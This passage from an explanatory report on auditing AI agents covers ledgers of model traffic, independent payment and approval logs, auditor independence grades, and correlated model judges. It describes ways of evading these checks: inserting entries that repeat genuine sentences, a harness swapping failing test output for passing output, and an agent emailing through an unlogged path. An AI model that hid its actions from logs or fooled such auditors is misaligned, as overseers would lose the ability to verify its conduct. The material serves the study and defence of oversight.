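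A model that knew the rules also tried to add 100 invented entries without being detected. The comparison caught all 65 that contained new text but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the record, because it checked only whether a sentence had occurred, not how often. A dishonest refund harness could likewise record the supervisor's single approval of 120 euros twice to cover two refunds. A stricter rule caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

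### Where the ledger falls short

A harness can deceive the model as well as the auditor. In 14 further runs, Dai and colleagues set up a harness to replace a failing test's output with passing output before the model saw it. The false result then entered the ledger's record of the model traffic. The exit code revealed the replacement in all 11 runs that had a failed result to replace. If the refund harness told the model that a supervisor had approved 140 euros, the model traffic would contain the same false approval, and the auditor would need the approval server's own log to detect it.

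The comparison also doesn't check the prompts that the harness writes. It can't check the text of a run's last tool output, because the harness never sends that text back to the model. One of the two alterations it missed in the main GPT-5.5 test was in such an output.

The operator of the ledger could rewrite it, so checking it requires a copy held by someone else. The researchers retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls in the test, and these matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only 73% of the calls.

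These results come from five harnesses and fourteen coding tasks of at most seven minutes each, with one operator. Nobody has tested the method on a guardrail or a customer-service agent. The ledger didn't make the model readers better at naming faults, and the researchers didn't ask them to use it to look for alterations. Until someone tests whether they can do this, an auditor should leave the comparison to code.

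### From one refund to a claim about all of them

A customer wants to know whether one verdict was right. The marketplace is more likely to ask whether a supervisor really approves every large refund, as the shop advertises. Zhao calls such a claim auditable if its author specifies four things before anyone reaches a conclusion:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period it covers
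- the records needed to check it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the rule for deciding the outcome

The shop could claim that every refund above 100 euros that its agent issued in September had a supervisor's approval for that order and amount, as version 3 requires. The records would be the payment provider's list, the approval server's log and the guardrail's verdict records. If the shop settles the claim and the records in advance, it can't drop a week that contradicts the claim after seeing the results.

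The claim is supported if the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope and that every action complied with the policy. It is contradicted if the records show that at least one action in scope broke the policy. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

Zhao adapts this from professional auditing but leaves out sampling and materiality (whether an error is large enough to matter). A shop with 1,000 refunds a day would therefore fail the test after one honest mistake. The shop might prefer to claim that at least 99.9% of large refunds had approval, which would need a different decision rule.

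The shop can also choose a claim that is easy to support. The September claim doesn't cover a 140-euro refund split into 90 and 50, so it could be supported even if the agent split refunds this way every day. Readers need to compare the audited claim with what the shop advertises.

### Why the shop's own log can't support "every"

Zhao proves that a log written only by the audited party can never support a claim that every action complied. The proof compares two possible histories that leave identical logs. Suppose that in one, the agent issued large refunds of 120 and 110 euros in September, both with approval. In the other, it also refunded 150 euros without approval, and the shop left that refund out of the log.

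A decision rule that reads only the log must therefore give the same answer for both. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent issued the 150 euros, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so the only safe answer is "undecidable". The same is true of any log that shows no violation, however long, because the shop could always have left out one more refund.

Signatures, hash chains and deposited hashes don't change this, because they protect only the entries in the log, and the 150-euro refund was never logged. The log has integrity in both versions of September, even though it is complete in only one.

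The proof assumes that the shop may omit actions from the log but never invents them. Invented entries, like aider's false records, would only make the log less reliable, so the conclusion still holds.

The argument no longer works if the missing refund would have to appear somewhere outside the shop's control. If all refunds go through one payment provider, the provider's list of refunds would include the 150 euros in one version of September and not in the other. But that list doesn't support the claim on its own if the shop can also pay refunds through another provider.

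Approvals need an independent record for the same reason. If only the harness records them, its log could look the same even if no supervisor had approved anything in September.

### Why one exception can refute it

Suppose the payment provider's list shows that the agent refunded 150 euros, and the approval server's log, which is complete for September, contains no approval for it. Then the claim about every large refund is false. The auditor can conclude this even if half the shop's verdict records are missing, because no other record could make the claim true.

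The approval log needs to be complete for the relevant period. If entries are missing from just before the refund, the approval may have been among them, so the auditor can't call the refund a violation.

A dishonest shop has a reason to lose records, because a verdict of "undecidable" looks better than "contradicted". Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the needed information. The marketplace could settle this in a contract that treats a missing approval log as a breach, whatever the log would have shown.

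### An email claim in five states of evidence

Zhao takes the firm that claims a person approves every external email and follows it through five states of evidence. Policy P-7, version 3, covers emails with attachments. Before the agent sends one outside the firm, a signed-in person must approve a grant that names the recipient and contains the attachment's hash. The audited claim is that every such email sent in March 2026 met this policy.

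The agent logs its own actions, the authorization server logs the grants, and the mail gateway logs every delivery with the attachment's hash.

In state A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step and lets the agent email any domain. The configuration shows what the agent could do but not what it sent in March, so the claim is undecidable.

In state B, the auditor can check one email in all three logs. The authorization server recorded a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the email four seconds later. The recipient and the hash match across the logs, so this email complied. To support the claim, the auditor would also have to match every other delivery in March.

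In state C, the user confirmed the email to a press address only in the chat window. The authorization server's complete log has no grant for it, so this one email contradicts the whole March claim. The auditor still can't tell what the user understood or intended.

In state D, the agent's log lists no grant for another email, and the authorization server's log for that hour is missing, so that email is undecidable.

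In state E, the agent's signed, hash-chained log passes verification, but it lists three external emails with attachments, while the gateway lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth through an unlogged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. No grant covers the fourth email, but the auditor can't call it the agent's violation without knowing who sent it.

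In state C, the press email contradicts the claim partly because the agent's own log shows that the agent sent it. If the firm had left it out of that log, the email would have been undecidable, like the extra one in state E. Zhao proposes that the gateway record which program sends each email, so that the firm gains nothing by leaving an email out of the log.

No agent was run for this example, and Zhao has not tested the method. A proper test would plant known violations, remove some of the records and count how often auditors reach the right outcome.

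### Who may act as the auditor

In the email example, the firm's identity team exports the grants and its IT department exports the deliveries. Both records are independent of the team that runs the agent, so they are enough for a manager checking on that team. They are not enough for a customer who distrusts the whole firm, because the firm itself produces them.

The protocol in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* grades an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects:

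| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What an AI auditor shares with the agent | Strongest protection of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model family and tools | None, only the agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team with the same reporting line | Some tools or hosting, with a different model version | A log that the agent can't edit |
| 2 | An outside firm that the company pays | At most the cloud provider | Signed records, with hashes held by an outside witness |
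| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays | No trained component | Records made inside trusted hardware |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores. An auditor appointed by a regulator still gets a 0 if it uses the agent's own model and relies on the agent's account of itself. If a company won't disclose which models are involved, the score in the middle column can't be higher than 1. A named person has to sign the opinion, whatever the grade.

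Evidence can have a high grade and still be incomplete. For example, trusted hardware could prove that an unmodified SWE-agent wrote a record, but the record would still lack the refused tool calls.

The protocol therefore also checks whether each observation finished, what it was meant to cover and what it left out. It cites a register of web pages in which 74 readings stopped exactly at the software's size limit. Each of their hashes is correct but covers only part of the page. Similarly, if the shop's export tool stops after 1,000 rows, it could produce a correctly signed list of refunds with the last few hundred missing.

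### Why more model auditors may not help

Several language models can agree because they make the same mistakes. The protocol cites a study by Kohli in which nine model judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent ones. For n judges whose errors have a correlation of ρ ("rho"), the number of independent judges they are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation ρ between judges is about 0.44, nine judges are equivalent to two independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1/0.44, or about 2.3, independent judges.

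Suppose two judges each miss 10% of the refunds that broke the policy. If their errors are independent, both miss the same bad refund 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.44, this rises to

0.1² + 0.44 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 0.05, or 5%

The second judge would then miss about half of the bad refunds that the first one missed. Kohli's judges rated generated text, and nobody has measured the correlation for agent audits.

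*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* also uses a mathematical model to compare auditors on violations that the agent itself missed. An outside firm that uses the agent's own model family reports 8.9% of these violations in its worst category. An internal team with different models, fixed checks and attested records reports 51.6%. Both figures come from assumed values, not measurements, and the paper warns against treating them as expected detection rates. The comparison also leaves out anything that human auditors find for themselves, which could make the outside firm look worse than it is. Still, the comparison is a good reason to ask an outside auditor which model it uses.

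The refund shop can avoid much of this problem because code can check clauses 1 to 3 without a model, by comparing the payment provider's list with the approvals. The shop's own staff could run this comparison every day. For the marketplace, an auditor the shop doesn't pay should get the list directly from the payment provider. A person, or at least a model from a different family than the agent's, should read a sample of the messages behind clause 4.
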